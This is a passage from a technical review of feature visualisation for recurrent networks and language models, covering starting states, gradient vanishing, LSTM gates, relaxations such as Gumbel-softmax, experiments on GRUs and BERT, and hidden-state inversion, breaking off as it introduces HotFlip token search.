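*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) says that the user can provide the initial state, set it to zero or let the network learn it. Zero is the easiest choice to reproduce, and it is the right one for studying how a network responds at the beginning of a document if the network always starts documents from a zero state. By the middle of a document, the network is usually in some other state.

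In the master's thesis *An Integrative Approach to Visualizing Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lopes (2020) optimised the input to an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network has two LSTM layers with a hidden dimension of 256 and classified 84.64 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Each word enters as a vector of 100 numbers. Lopes drew one vector at random within the range of the real word vectors, then changed it by gradient ascent until the activation stopped rising noticeably.

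Given only the finished vector, the classifier was 98 per cent confident that the review was positive. Lopes then looked for the ten vocabulary words whose vectors pointed in the most similar directions. Lopes reports that four were film ratings, including bad ones such as "3/10" as well as good ones, and attributes this mix to the comparison, which ignores a vector's length. As a check, Lopes ran every word of the 25,000-word vocabulary through the network, and ratings again came out on top. The gradient therefore seems to have led to something the classifier responds to.

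The result shows very little about recurrence, though, because the input is a single word and there is no previous hidden vector. If the starting state is zero, the recurrent weights and the forget gate both multiply zero and have no effect. For that one step, the LSTM behaves as a two-layer feedforward network.

Lopes planned to repeat the optimisation with words already read, which would have made the state matter. However, the thesis reports only results without a preceding hidden vector and leaves the effect of preceding and following words to future work. Comparing results with and without preceding words would have helped with one of Lopes's own cases, in which the classifier was 84 per cent confident that a positive review of *Toy Story 4* was negative. LIME, a method that estimates how much each word influenced a prediction, attributed this mainly to "Toy", "Story", "4" and "numbers".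 As Lopes points out, the optimised vector describes the classifier's behaviour independently of any review, so it could not explain the mistake.

Another of Lopes's experiments hints that the state matters. Lopes searched the training reviews for pairs of words whose activations resembled those for "Toy Story". The closest matches were "In 1988", "In an" and "Awful Movie", and most matches across two searches were the opening words of reviews. Lopes suggests that pairs from the middle of a review were too different because the network had processed them with a state left by earlier words, whereas it had processed "Toy Story" without one. This is plausible, but it rests on two searches and assumes that the network processed each training review from the beginning, not pair by pair. The thesis doesn't make clear which it did.

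### Typical and optimised starting states

A more realistic choice is to run the network on real data and start from the state it reaches. Averaging many such states can produce one that is not typical. If the one-unit network is near 0.995 half the time and near −0.995 the other half, the average is 0, a state it leaves after the slightest disturbance.

It seems better to keep a sample of real states and maximise the average activation over all of them. Like the random shifts and rotations in the image programs, this favours inputs that work under many conditions. In the one-unit example, constant inputs of +1 give about 0.999 from the upper state and −0.952 from the lower one, for an average of 0.02. Inputs of −1 give an average of −0.02. These averages show that the input matters little once the unit has settled, but they hide how much the result depends on the starting state, so a researcher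 would want to look at the individual results too.

The program can also optimise the starting state together with the input. It then searches for the combination of memory and input that produces the highest activation, and that activation may come entirely from the memory. In the one-unit example, the program would push $h_0$ to its upper limit, and almost any input would then give a high activation. For an LSTM, it could choose a cell state far larger than any the network reaches in use. The problem is worse in recent models with matrix states. In Qwen3.5, for example, the program could adjust almost a thousand times as many numbers in the state as in an input of twelve token embeddings.

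One could require that the network can reach the optimised state from zero by reading some earlier sequence. But then the program has to find that sequence, and the starting state becomes part of a longer input. A transformer has a similar problem with the text before the part under study, although each of its stored entries belongs to a particular token. Fixed-point analysis avoids the problem by searching directly for stable states such as 0.995.

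### Why a unit can retain information without a gradient

Even after a researcher has chosen a step and a starting state, gradient ascent may fail to show which early inputs matter. The effect of input $x_k$ on an activation at step $T$ passes through every state in between. By the chain rule, and leaving out any direct path around the state,

$\frac{\partial a_T}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial a_T}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_k}$

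In the one-unit network, each factor in the product is $3(1-h_i^2)$. With zero input, the unit holds its value near 0.995 indefinitely, but the factor there is only about 0.03. Over ten steps the product is about $10^{-15}$, which is zero for most practical purposes.

The retention and the tiny gradient have the same cause. At 0.995 the tanh curve is almost flat, so a small disturbance dies out within a few steps, which makes the stored value robust. A gradient measures the effect of a small disturbance, so it is almost zero even when a sufficiently different early input would have put the unit in the opposite state.

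A unit that forgets its starting state can have a much larger gradient than one that retains it. If the weight is 0.5 instead of 3, and the unit again starts at 0.995 with zero inputs, the activation falls to about 0.0009 after ten steps. The gradient with respect to the starting state is about 0.0007, roughly a trillion times larger than for the unit that retained its value, so ranking the two units' memories by gradient alone would put them in the wrong order.

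The original unit's gradient can also explode with the same weights, depending on the unit's state. At $h = 0$, each step multiplies the gradient by 3, so ten steps multiply it by 59,049. If the first input is 0.00001 and the rest are zero, the unit ends up near 0.995, but changing the first input to −0.00001 makes it end up near −0.995.

Researchers first studied this problem in training, where the gradient contains the same product but changes the weights instead of the input. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) describes a trade-off between learning efficiently by gradient descent and retaining information for long periods. The one-unit network is a simple example of this trade-off.

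Pascanu and colleagues give conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients in networks with many units. In a tanh network, if the recurrent matrix shortens every vector it multiplies, the effect of distant steps must vanish exponentially. Gradients can explode only if the matrix lengthens some vectors, but they don't always explode when it does, so the weight of 3 in the example permits an explosion without guaranteeing one.

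Pascanu and colleagues also explain the problem in terms of attractors, which are states that a network settles into from a range of nearby starting points, called a basin. If the gradient with respect to an earlier state vanishes, the network is close to settling, and would have reached the same attractor from any state near that earlier one. When the state crosses from one basin to another, a tiny change can lead to a very different outcome, and the gradient can explode. They note that an input may contain a pattern that triggers such a crossing. That pattern would be very useful for visualising a unit, but deep inside a basin the gradient is almost no help in finding it.

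Their remedy for exploding gradients is to scale the whole gradient down when it exceeds a threshold. This should work just as well when optimizing the inputs instead of the weights. It doesn't help with vanishing gradients, because scaling everything by the same factor leaves an early input's share of the gradient as small as before.

### What LSTM gates relieve

An LSTM carries information through time more directly. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes the design as using recurrent connections with a fixed weight of 1 to deal with vanishing gradients. In an LSTM with forget gates, the forget gate $f_t$ replaces that fixed weight. If the gates stay the same, a small change in a cell entry is multiplied by $f_t$ at the next step.

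With a forget gate of 0.99, about 90 per cent of the gradient survives ten steps and 37 per cent survives a hundred. With a gate of 0.9, only about 0.003 per cent survives a hundred steps. Gates therefore help a great deal if they stay very close to 1. Matrix states such as Mamba-2's also change by scaling and adding, so the gradient that passes directly through the state shrinks only as fast as the stored content does.

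Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether LSTM gradients reveal which inputs matter. They made sequences of 100 steps with 100 random numbers at each step, then added 1 to a block of those numbers in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. They trained an LSTM to tell the classes apart and scored how well the gradient of its output matched the altered block, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

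| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Overlap with added attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The middle row is the most informative because the LSTM classified almost every sequence correctly, yet the gradient hardly overlapped with the block. The LSTM must therefore have kept information from the block through thirty steps of noise. In the first row, accuracy was 53.4 per cent, which is close to guessing. The LSTM had not learned the task, so this row cannot show whether the gradient fails to reflect a successful memory.

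The overlap score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their location, so uniformly small gradients would score near zero even if they were largest in the right place. The LSTM scored only 0.019 even for the late block. However, Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in an LSTM that classified brain scans by the task a person was doing. Its gradients were much larger at the last few steps.

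They trace the effect to the forget gate, using the approximation

$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$

This probably overstates the loss because it applies the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step, whereas the cell state passes from one step to the next without going through either. The conclusion that $f_t$ controls how much gradient survives still holds for the cell's direct route.

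The last column of the table is for a modified LSTM whose attention mechanism gives it direct access to all earlier inputs at every step. This network classified all three kinds of sequence perfectly, and its gradients matched the block better. But someone who wants to understand an existing LSTM would have to train a new network with this modification, and it may solve the task differently.

Taking the mean over steps can also help, because each input then affects the mean at its own step without passing through later states. However, this favours an input's immediate effect over its effect through memory. It is also not always enough, since Ismail and colleagues report that LSTMs that pool their outputs over time still gave poor maps in their tests.

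### Recurrence with four letters

Lanchantin and colleagues applied the same optimisation to three kinds of network trained on the same DNA data, which allows a fairly direct comparison. They used convolutional classifiers, LSTMs, and networks with a convolutional layer followed by an LSTM. The survey mentioned earlier describes only the first kind. Each LSTM read the sequence in both directions. The input was a matrix with a column for each of 101 positions and a row for each of the four DNA letters, and the program treated its entries as continuous numbers.

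For each trained network, Lanchantin and colleagues optimised an input to maximise the score for "binds", with a penalty on large entries. They compared this input with the patterns biologists had recorded for the same protein, which existed for 57 of their 108 datasets. It matched a known pattern in 19 cases for the convolutional networks, 11 for the LSTMs and 13 for the combined networks. They describe the recurrent networks' results as less clear, although some parts of the patterns stood out.

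The method worked on recurrent networks, but less well. The reason is harder to establish. The known patterns are short, which suits convolutional filters. The combined networks matched fewer known patterns than the convolutional networks, even though they classified DNA most accurately, with a mean score of 0.925 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.902 for the convolutional networks and 0.876 for the LSTMs. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the recurrent layer captures relationships between patterns, which a comparison with one short pattern at a time would miss.

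### Motion and other continuous signals

Motion data is continuous, so it avoids the problem of discrete inputs. Patil's tool, SkeletonVis, lets a user choose a class or hidden unit of an LSTM, a recorded movement and a number of optimisation steps. Starting from a recording partly solves the problem of the starting state. The LSTM still begins at the first frame, but by the middle of a throw, for example, it is in a state that real movement produces, at least until the optimisation changes the recording substantially.

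SkeletonVis enforces its anatomical limits by replacing each gradient update with the closest one that satisfies them. For example, the angle at the middle of the spine must stay between 160 and 180 degrees. One hidden unit's response to throws was highest when the person began as low to the ground as possible. People want this sort of finding from feature visualisation because it describes an input the unit responds to more strongly than the original, and researchers could check it with new recordings.

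The optimisation eventually produced a contorted figure that satisfied all these limits, which apply to each frame separately. Patil proposes adding limits on acceleration and preventing body parts from passing through each other.

A bigger limitation is that the gradient leaves out a frame's effect on later steps. The share it omits depends on the state. In the one-unit example near $h = 0$, the effects of an input over five steps are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, so the first is less than 1 per cent of the total. Near $h = 0.995$, the first is about 97 per cent of the total. Patil's network could lie anywhere between these cases, and its visualisations may miss movements that matter because they affect what the LSTM does later.

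Other work on continuous sequences is useful mainly as a comparison, because the networks were not recurrent. In *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024) introduced Sequence Dreaming and tested it on FordA, a set of engine recordings with 500 measurements each. Their classifier was a convolutional network that processed each recording all at once, carrying no state from one time step to the next. They penalised large values and abrupt changes, blurred the signal, and sometimes added noise to help the optimisation continue when it got stuck.

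The synthetic signals activated the network as intended, but Schlegel and colleagues found that they lay far from the training data in Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far something is from the average while allowing for the usual correlations. Among the real recordings, the largest distances for the two classes were about 56 and 34. For the synthetic signals meant to represent the centre of each class, they were about 124 million and 56 million.

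The measure exaggerates the difference, because a tiny ripple that real recordings almost never contain can produce an enormous distance. Schlegel and colleagues themselves do not consider it the best comparison. An earlier method by Ellis and colleagues, which works with the signal's frequencies, came much closer, with distances of about 23,800 and 54. Image networks have the same trouble with high-frequency patterns, so the problem is not specific to recurrent networks.

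Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, synthesised inputs for video networks that were also convolutional. One part of their main network reads an image, and another reads a short stack of frames showing the direction and speed of motion at each point. Starting from noise in both, the program maximised a channel's activation over all locations, with a penalty on variation:

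$R(x) = \sum\left[\kappa\left((\nabla_x x)^2 + (\nabla_y x)^2\right) + \chi(\nabla_t x)^2\right]$

The weight $\kappa$ controls how smooth the result is within a frame, and $\chi$ controls how slowly it changes from frame to frame.

The choice of $\chi$ changed what a unit appeared to respond to. With a strong penalty on change over time, one unit's preferred motion was a round object moving in a straight line, which suggested billiards. With no such penalty, it was an accelerating burst in several directions, perhaps like balls scattering after a shot. For another unit, strong smoothing in space and time produced something like a drummer's head movements, while removing the penalty over time produced rapid movement where the hands would strike the drum.

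Feichtenhofer and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that units respond to a pattern over a range of speeds, since all these inputs activated them strongly. That seems reasonable, and it means that a single video would make this range look narrower than it is. Anyone extending the method to a recurrent network would face the same choice, as well as having to choose the time step and starting state. A penalty on rapid change also assumes that neighbouring inputs are similar, which is true of video frames but usually not of words.

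## Turning text into something gradients can change

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler use colours to explain why text cannot change in small steps. A program can turn a green pixel red by gradually lowering its green value and raising its red value, and every colour along the way is a valid pixel. It can't gradually change the word "green" into the word "red", because there are no words in between.

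A program can still use gradients to adjust the embeddings, but the resulting vectors will almost never match real words. Researchers have therefore let the program use vectors that match no word during the optimisation and convert them to real words afterwards. Their methods differ mainly in how far these vectors can be from the embeddings of real words.

### Optimising the embeddings directly

The simplest method treats embeddings like pixels. For an input of $T$ words, the program looks for

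$(e_1^*,\dots,e_T^*) = \arg\max_{e_1,\dots,e_T} a(e_1,\dots,e_T)$

where $e_t$ is the vector at position $t$ and $a$ is the target's activation. It then replaces each optimised vector with the nearest word's embedding. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

A two-word vocabulary shows what can go wrong. Suppose the words' embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit multiplies the two coordinates, so that $a(u,v) = uv$. Each word scores 0. Gradient ascent from a point such as (0.5, 0.4) increases both coordinates without limit, and the score at (10, 10) is 100. If the program keeps the vector's length at 1, the highest score it can reach is 0.5, at about (0.71, 0.71). That point is equally close to both words, and rounding it to either one returns the score to 0.

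An optimised vector can also affect a real model quite differently from the word nearest to it. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) examines continuous prompts, which are vectors that researchers optimise to make a language model perform a task. It found continuous prompts that solve a task well even though their nearest words form an arbitrary text, which can even be the definition of a contradictory task. These prompts performed within 2 per cent of the best continuous prompt of the same size. Larger models allowed a closer match to the arbitrary text with a smaller drop in accuracy. The researchers looked for such prompts deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often the nearest words mislead by accident, but it does mean that those words alone are weak evidence of what a prompt does.

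### Mixing words

The program can also change the one-hot vectors instead of the embeddings. Since $e_t = Ex_t$, where $E$ is the embedding matrix and $x_t$ is the one-hot vector, it can let the entries of $x_t$ take any value and maximise

$a(Ex_1,\dots,Ex_T)$

Lanchantin and colleagues did this with the four letters of DNA. In the two-word example, a weight of 10 on each word scores 100, and so does a weight of −10 on each, although a word can't appear in a sentence a negative number of times. Using the embedding matrix does little to keep the search near real words, because a vocabulary usually has many more words than an embedding has dimensions, so unrestricted weights let the program reach practically any point in the embedding space.

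A softmax prevents negative and oversized weights. The program adjusts a list of unrestricted numbers $z_t$, one for each word in the vocabulary, and turns them into weights:

$p_{t,v} = \frac{e^{z_{t,v}}}{\sum_w e^{z_{t,w}}}$

Here $v$ and $w$ are words. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model receives the mixture $Ep_t$. If the first word in the two-word example has weight $p$ and the second has weight $1-p$, the unit's activation is $p(1-p)$. The activation is highest, at 0.25, when the mixture is half of each word. Rounding that mixture to either word gives an activation of 0 again.

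Linder and Seelig (2021), in *Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design*, describe two further problems with softmax mixtures, which they met when designing DNA and protein sequences. The derivative of a weight is

$\frac{\partial p_v}{\partial z_w} = p_w\,(\mathbb{1}_{v=w} - p_v)$

where $\mathbb{1}_{v=w}$ is 1 if $v$ and $w$ are the same word and 0 otherwise. With two words, the derivative of $p$ with respect to its own $z$ is 0.25 when the weights are equal but only about 0.001 when $p$ reaches 0.999. The closer the mixture gets to a single word, the harder it is for the program to change its mind. The network has also been through training that included only one-hot inputs, so its response to a mixture may be meaningless.

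Linder and Seelig tested the softmax method on five networks that make predictions from DNA or RNA. It had not converged for most of them after 20,000 updates. These sequences use only four letters, so a huge vocabulary cannot be the only reason relaxed inputs are difficult.

### Adding noise and lowering the temperature

One way to make mixtures more like single words is to divide the softmax's inputs by a temperature $\tau$ and gradually lower $\tau$. If two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, their weights become about 0.983 and 0.017 at a temperature of 0.1. The mixture's score in the two-word example then falls from 0.24 to about 0.017, close to what a real word would get.

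Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, combine a temperature with random noise. They developed the method for training networks that make discrete random choices, but it also works for optimising an input. The weights become

$y_{t,v} = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_{t,v} + g_{t,v})/\tau\right)}{\sum_w \exp\left((\log p_{t,w} + g_{t,w})/\tau\right)}$

with a fresh random number $g_{t,v} = -\log(-\log u)$ for each word, where $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This kind of noise has a useful property. If one simply picks the word with the highest $\log p_{t,v} + g_{t,v}$, each word comes up with exactly the probability $p_{t,v}$. As the temperature approaches 0, the mixture $y_t$ therefore turns into a random draw of one word, and the program is maximising the average activation of real words drawn from $p_t$.

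In the two-word example, if $p_t$ gives both words a weight of one half, the mixture always scores 0.25 without noise. With noise, its average score is about 0.17 at a temperature of 1 and 0.025 at a temperature of 0.1, so the reward for mixing the words disappears as the temperature falls.

Low temperatures make the gradient erratic. At a temperature of 0.1, the derivative of the first word's weight is 2.5 if the noise produces an even mixture, but only about 0.01 if it produces a weight of 0.999. A few draws therefore contribute far more to the gradient than the many that contribute almost nothing. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature, where the gradients are steadier, and lower it to a small value above 0.

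They also describe a straight-through version, which gives the network a single real word but calculates the gradient as if the network had received the mixture. The activation is therefore always one that real text produces, but the gradient can still point the wrong way. If the unit in the two-word example receives the first word, the gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 1). By this gradient, switching to the second word should raise the activation by 1. The switch actually leaves the activation unchanged, and the gradient at the second word points back to the first.

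Linder and Seelig's method used straight-through gradients and rescaled the numbers behind the weights at every update so that none grew too large. On three of the five networks, 200 updates gave results at least as good as 20,000 updates of the older methods. The straight-through gradient also did better than Gumbel sampling on several tasks. But there were only four letters to choose from for DNA and 20 for proteins, and the gradient's prediction of a swap's effect is probably less reliable with tens of thousands of words.

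### A test on two small GRUs

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tested all these relaxations except the straight-through version on a recurrent language model. They rebuilt Imaginet, an architecture in which two GRUs read the same sentence through shared word embeddings. One GRU is a language model that predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the sentence describes. Each word embedding and each GRU's hidden state has 1,024 numbers. They trained the model on 566,435 image captions.

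They first chose 160 units at random from the projection layer, which turns a GRU's state into its predictions. In the language model, each unit gives the score for one possible next word, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For each unit, they optimised an input with every method, converted it to real words, and measured the activation those words produced. They compared the results with a corpus search, which picks the existing text that activates the unit most.

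Only Gumbel-softmax did better than corpus search. Embedding optimisation, unrestricted weights and the plain softmax were not competitive. The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word's embedding, so replacing them with real words changed them a great deal.

Poerner and colleagues had to change the target for the GRUs' hidden states. Many inputs push a single hidden unit close to the tanh function's limit of 1, so most methods would get close to that limit and comparing them would reveal little. The researchers instead grouped hidden units whose activations tended to rise and fall together on phrases from the corpus, and maximised each group's average activation. Gumbel-softmax again beat corpus search, and its advantage was statistically significant for both GRUs and both kinds of target ($p < 0.001$ in each case).

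The paper prints some of the five-word inputs. Their misspellings come from Imaginet's dictionary.

| Target | Corpus search | Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Visual unit 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| Visual unit 657 | fighter jet flying in formation (31.25) | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight (37.82) |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
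| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |
| Next word "left" | a giraffe looks to its (10.64) | fest stares stares to their (13.22) |

The numbers in brackets are activations. In the paper's seven examples, the synthetic input raised the activation by 16 to 43 per cent.

The "race" unit is the best argument for synthesising text. The top phrase from the corpus suggests that the unit responds to horse racing, while the synthetic input contains words for both horses and motorbikes. Few captions mention both, so the corpus was unlikely to contain a five-word phrase that combines them. However, this compares only the top phrase from each method, and motorbikes might well have appeared elsewhere in the corpus's top twenty.

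The synthetic inputs also suggest that the two GRUs differ in their sensitivity to function words. Inputs for the visual units are mostly lists of content words, whereas those for the language model sometimes have suitable function words just before the predicted word, as in "under an" for "umbrella". This difference is hard to see with corpus search, because real phrases contain function words whether or not the unit responds to them. The arm in DeepDream's synthetic dumbbells was informative for the same reason. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) point out in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that the result agrees with an earlier study of Imaginet by Kádár and colleagues, which also found the language model more sensitive to function words. Two of the three wrote that study with Kádár, so theirs is not a fully independent assessment.

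Poerner and colleagues assumed that a higher activation makes a better explanation, and did not test whether the synthetic phrases help people predict what a unit does. When Borowski and colleagues ran such a test on images, photographs helped people more than synthetic images that activated the unit strongly. "Fest stares stares to their" activates the "left" unit more than "a giraffe looks to its", but a reader may not learn more from it.

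The experiment is still the most direct evidence that feature visualisation can work on a recurrent language model. But it involves very little recurrence. With five words, the gradient for the first word passes through only four state updates, usually too few for it to vanish. The outputs for the visual GRU look like unordered lists of keywords, so its units may depend little on word order. Poerner and colleagues also do not specify the starting state, which matters less for comparing methods on the same network than for understanding what a unit does in the middle of a document.

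### The attempt on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied Gumbel-softmax to units in BERT and found the results very unpredictable. The method produced sentences with high activations for some units and failed for others.

They made the task easier by starting each run from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the unit most, and by preventing the program from changing the special tokens that BERT expects at the beginning and end of the input. When they let it change those tokens too, the method failed completely. It succeeded more often when it could change only one word than when it could change the whole sentence, but even with one word it sometimes missed high activations. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish. They describe individual runs and do not report success rates, so it is unclear how often the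 method fails.

Their investigation of the failures is more useful. In one case, they let the program change a single word and also tried every word in BERT's vocabulary in that position. "Hands" activated the unit most. As the temperature fell, however, the program gave "hands" a very low weight, and its options eventually narrowed to the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the unit strongly.

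Adding a third word with embedding (−0.3, −0.3) to the two-word example can reproduce this. The new word scores 0.09, the highest of the three. Starting from equal weights, gradient ascent on the softmax mixture lowers the third word's weight, because that word cancels part of the other two's combined contribution. The mixture moves towards an even blend of the first two words, which scores 0.25. As the temperature falls, it narrows to one of them, and the score drops to 0. By then the third word's weight may be so small that its gradient has nearly vanished.

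Noise occasionally raises a discarded word's score, which gives the word some chance to return. Bäuerle and Wexler name the Gumbel-softmax trick but describe only the softmax and the temperature. If their program added no noise, it was more likely to lose words such as "hands".

They found another obstacle by looking at neighbouring embeddings. One unit responded strongly to "for", but the words with the most similar embeddings barely activated it, and none of those they displayed was among its thirty most activating words. Gradient ascent works best when activation rises gradually towards a good input. If activation is high only very close to "for", the gradient elsewhere doesn't show which direction leads there.

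### Matching a whole layer

Bäuerle and Wexler then changed the objective to matching the activations of an entire layer. They ran a sentence through BERT, recorded the layer's activations, and started again from a random sentence of the same length, optimizing it to bring its activations as close as possible to the recorded ones. This worked comparatively well, especially for early layers. For later layers, the optimization replaced some words with others of similar meaning, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues".

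Gumbel-softmax can therefore optimise text through BERT when the target contains enough information. A meaningless mixture of tokens can easily produce a high activation in a single unit, because that is only one number. A layer provides hundreds of numbers for every token, and a mixture that gets one of them right will usually get others wrong. Matching a layer also has a known correct answer, the original sentence, whereas someone who maximises a unit never knows how much higher the activation could go.

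In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, in transformers that read from left to right, two different texts have different final states with probability 1 after random initialisation and ordinary training. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a text exactly from the states at all its positions in one layer. It works from left to right. If the first four tokens are known, for example, the state at position five depends only on the fifth token, so the algorithm can try tokens until one reproduces that state.

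The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, or recurrent networks. A recurrent network's final state may not identify its input in practice, because different histories can produce almost identical states. In the one-unit network described earlier, suppose one history leaves the state at 0.99 and another at 0.995. After ten inputs of zero, the two states differ by less than $10^{-16}$, which is too little for a computer's usual number format to record. Someone who has the state after every token has a better chance of identifying the input, because they can test each token in turn, as SIPIT does.

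Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested continuous optimisation on this easier problem, using GPT-2 small and texts of ten tokens. For each position, their program optimises an embedding until it reproduces the recorded state, then looks up the nearest real tokens and runs the model on them one at a time. It recovered 66.9 per cent of the texts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

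Most of the improvement seems to come from the extra candidates, since more steps hardly helped with the tokens it got wrong. The 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The continuous search finds roughly the right region, and the program then has to check real tokens to find the right one. SIPIT, which tries a real token at every step, recovered all 100 texts in Słowikowski and Majewski's comparison. It took 0.65 seconds per token, while their most accurate setting recovered 96 per cent and took 30.6 seconds.

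Their errors were mostly common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. In BERT, too, the program often failed to reconstruct "for", "and" and commas. Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that BERT depends less on these words because they matter less to the meaning of a sentence. Słowikowski and Majewski instead say that in GPT-2, common words have many close neighbours in embedding space, so a tiny error leads to the wrong token. The wrong token produced a measurably different state in GPT-2, so a word that the program fails to reconstruct can still affect the model.

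### How far the best input is from any word

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach to Gumbel-softmax and removes the constraints. Baeumel and colleagues argue that forcing the input to become a word prevents finding the best input if it lies between words or far from all of them. Their method, feature textualization, lets the one-hot entries take any value and then examines the resulting embedding.

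They applied it to 924 units, a random tenth of each of BERT's 12 layers. The input was one optimised vector between the two special tokens. Because there was only one position to fill, they could also run all 30,522 words in the vocabulary through BERT and find the true best word for each unit.

| | Optimised input | Best real word |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Mean cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |
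| Mean length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The optimised input activated a unit about 33 times as much as the best word did, although its vector was only 1.3 times as long. The similarity of 0.124 between an optimised input and its nearest word is very low for BERT. For example, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.15 to "unit", and between 0.1 and 0.2 to about half the vocabulary. An optimised input is thus about as close to its nearest word as "sofa" is to a word picked at random. For 99.7 per cent of the units, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the unit most.

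Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single units do not encode words. They also argue that explaining a unit by its best word is unfaithful, because that word produces only about 3 per cent of the activation the unit can reach. That inference is doubtful because BERT never receives the optimised vectors in normal use, and the other 97 per cent may therefore have nothing to do with how it handles text. Unregularised images have the same problem, and the researchers acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs. Their comparison does show that rounding an unconstrained optimum to the nearest word is practically useless for single units in BERT. Since the inputs contained one word, it provides no evidence about units that respond to combinations of words.

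Groups of units gave better results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the units that the word activated most, relative to each unit's highest activation for any word. They then optimised an input for the whole group.

| Units in the group | Original word was the nearest word |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 250 | 67% |
| 450 | 65% |

They suggest that BERT may encode a word in a group of 250 to 450 units. They recognise that the procedure is partly circular, because they used the word to choose the units and then checked whether those units led back to it. This is closer to reconstructing a layer than to discovering what an unfamiliar unit does. As in the reconstruction experiments, a target with hundreds of numbers led the search back to a real word much more reliably than a single number did.

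### Why the GRUs and BERT gave different results

Poerner and colleagues succeeded on a recurrent model and Bäuerle and Wexler largely failed on a transformer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if recurrence were the main obstacle. Bäuerle and Wexler attribute their failure to BERT being much more complex than the models in earlier work. This is plausible, because Imaginet's input passes through one GRU, while BERT has 12 layers in which every token can affect every other, so BERT's activations probably change less smoothly as an embedding moves.

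But the two studies also chose different targets. Poerner and colleagues maximised output scores and groups of hidden units, and left out single hidden units because they were too easy to saturate. Bäuerle and Wexler maximised single units inside BERT. Training directly encourages an output score, such as the one for "umbrella", to be high after suitable text, so the score has a clear relationship to words. A single hidden unit doesn't need such a relationship for training to succeed. The results for groups of units in BERT support this explanation, because the same model and method produced recognisable words once the group was large enough.

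Bäuerle and Wexler also expected the method to work consistently, whereas Poerner and colleagues reported average improvements, which a method can achieve while failing on some units. Bäuerle and Wexler's runs began with sentences that were already among the best in a large corpus. At a high temperature, the program may move away from such a sentence and never find another as good. Poerner and colleagues compared their results with the best phrase in a collection of captions, which cover a much narrower range of subjects and leave more room for improvement.

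The difference in targets probably explains at least as much as the difference in complexity. These experiments can't separate the two effects because they have no target in common. Maximising BERT's own output scores with Poerner and colleagues' procedure would be a fairly easy way to find out.

Later work has mostly stopped using relaxed inputs to visualise units. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes continuous prompts and Gumbel-softmax as partial successes on smaller language models. Thompson and colleagues moved to token search because replacing an optimised embedding with the nearest token can remove most of the activation it produced. They still calculate a gradient for each word in the vocabulary, but use it only to choose which swaps to try. They then run the model on the new text, so a swap like the one in the two-word example, with a predicted gain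 of 1 and an actual gain of 0, counts as no improvement. The targets have also changed. Graham and colleagues optimise text for the latents of sparse autoencoders, which they consider more precise than single units because each latent should ideally correspond to one concept.

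## Searching over whole tokens

A language model in use takes only whole tokens as input, so a program can avoid the trouble with mixtures by using only whole tokens in its search. It replaces one token in a text with another, runs the model on the new text, and keeps the change if the target's activation is higher. The final text needs no rounding. But with Qwen3.5's vocabulary, there are almost three million ways to replace one token in a twelve-token text, and trying them all would mean running the model almost three million times for a single step.

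### Estimating the effect of a swap

Gradients can narrow the choice. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient with respect to the one-hot inputs to estimate what a swap would do. They applied the estimate to a classifier's loss. For an activation $a$, replacing token $v$ with token $w$ at position $t$ gives

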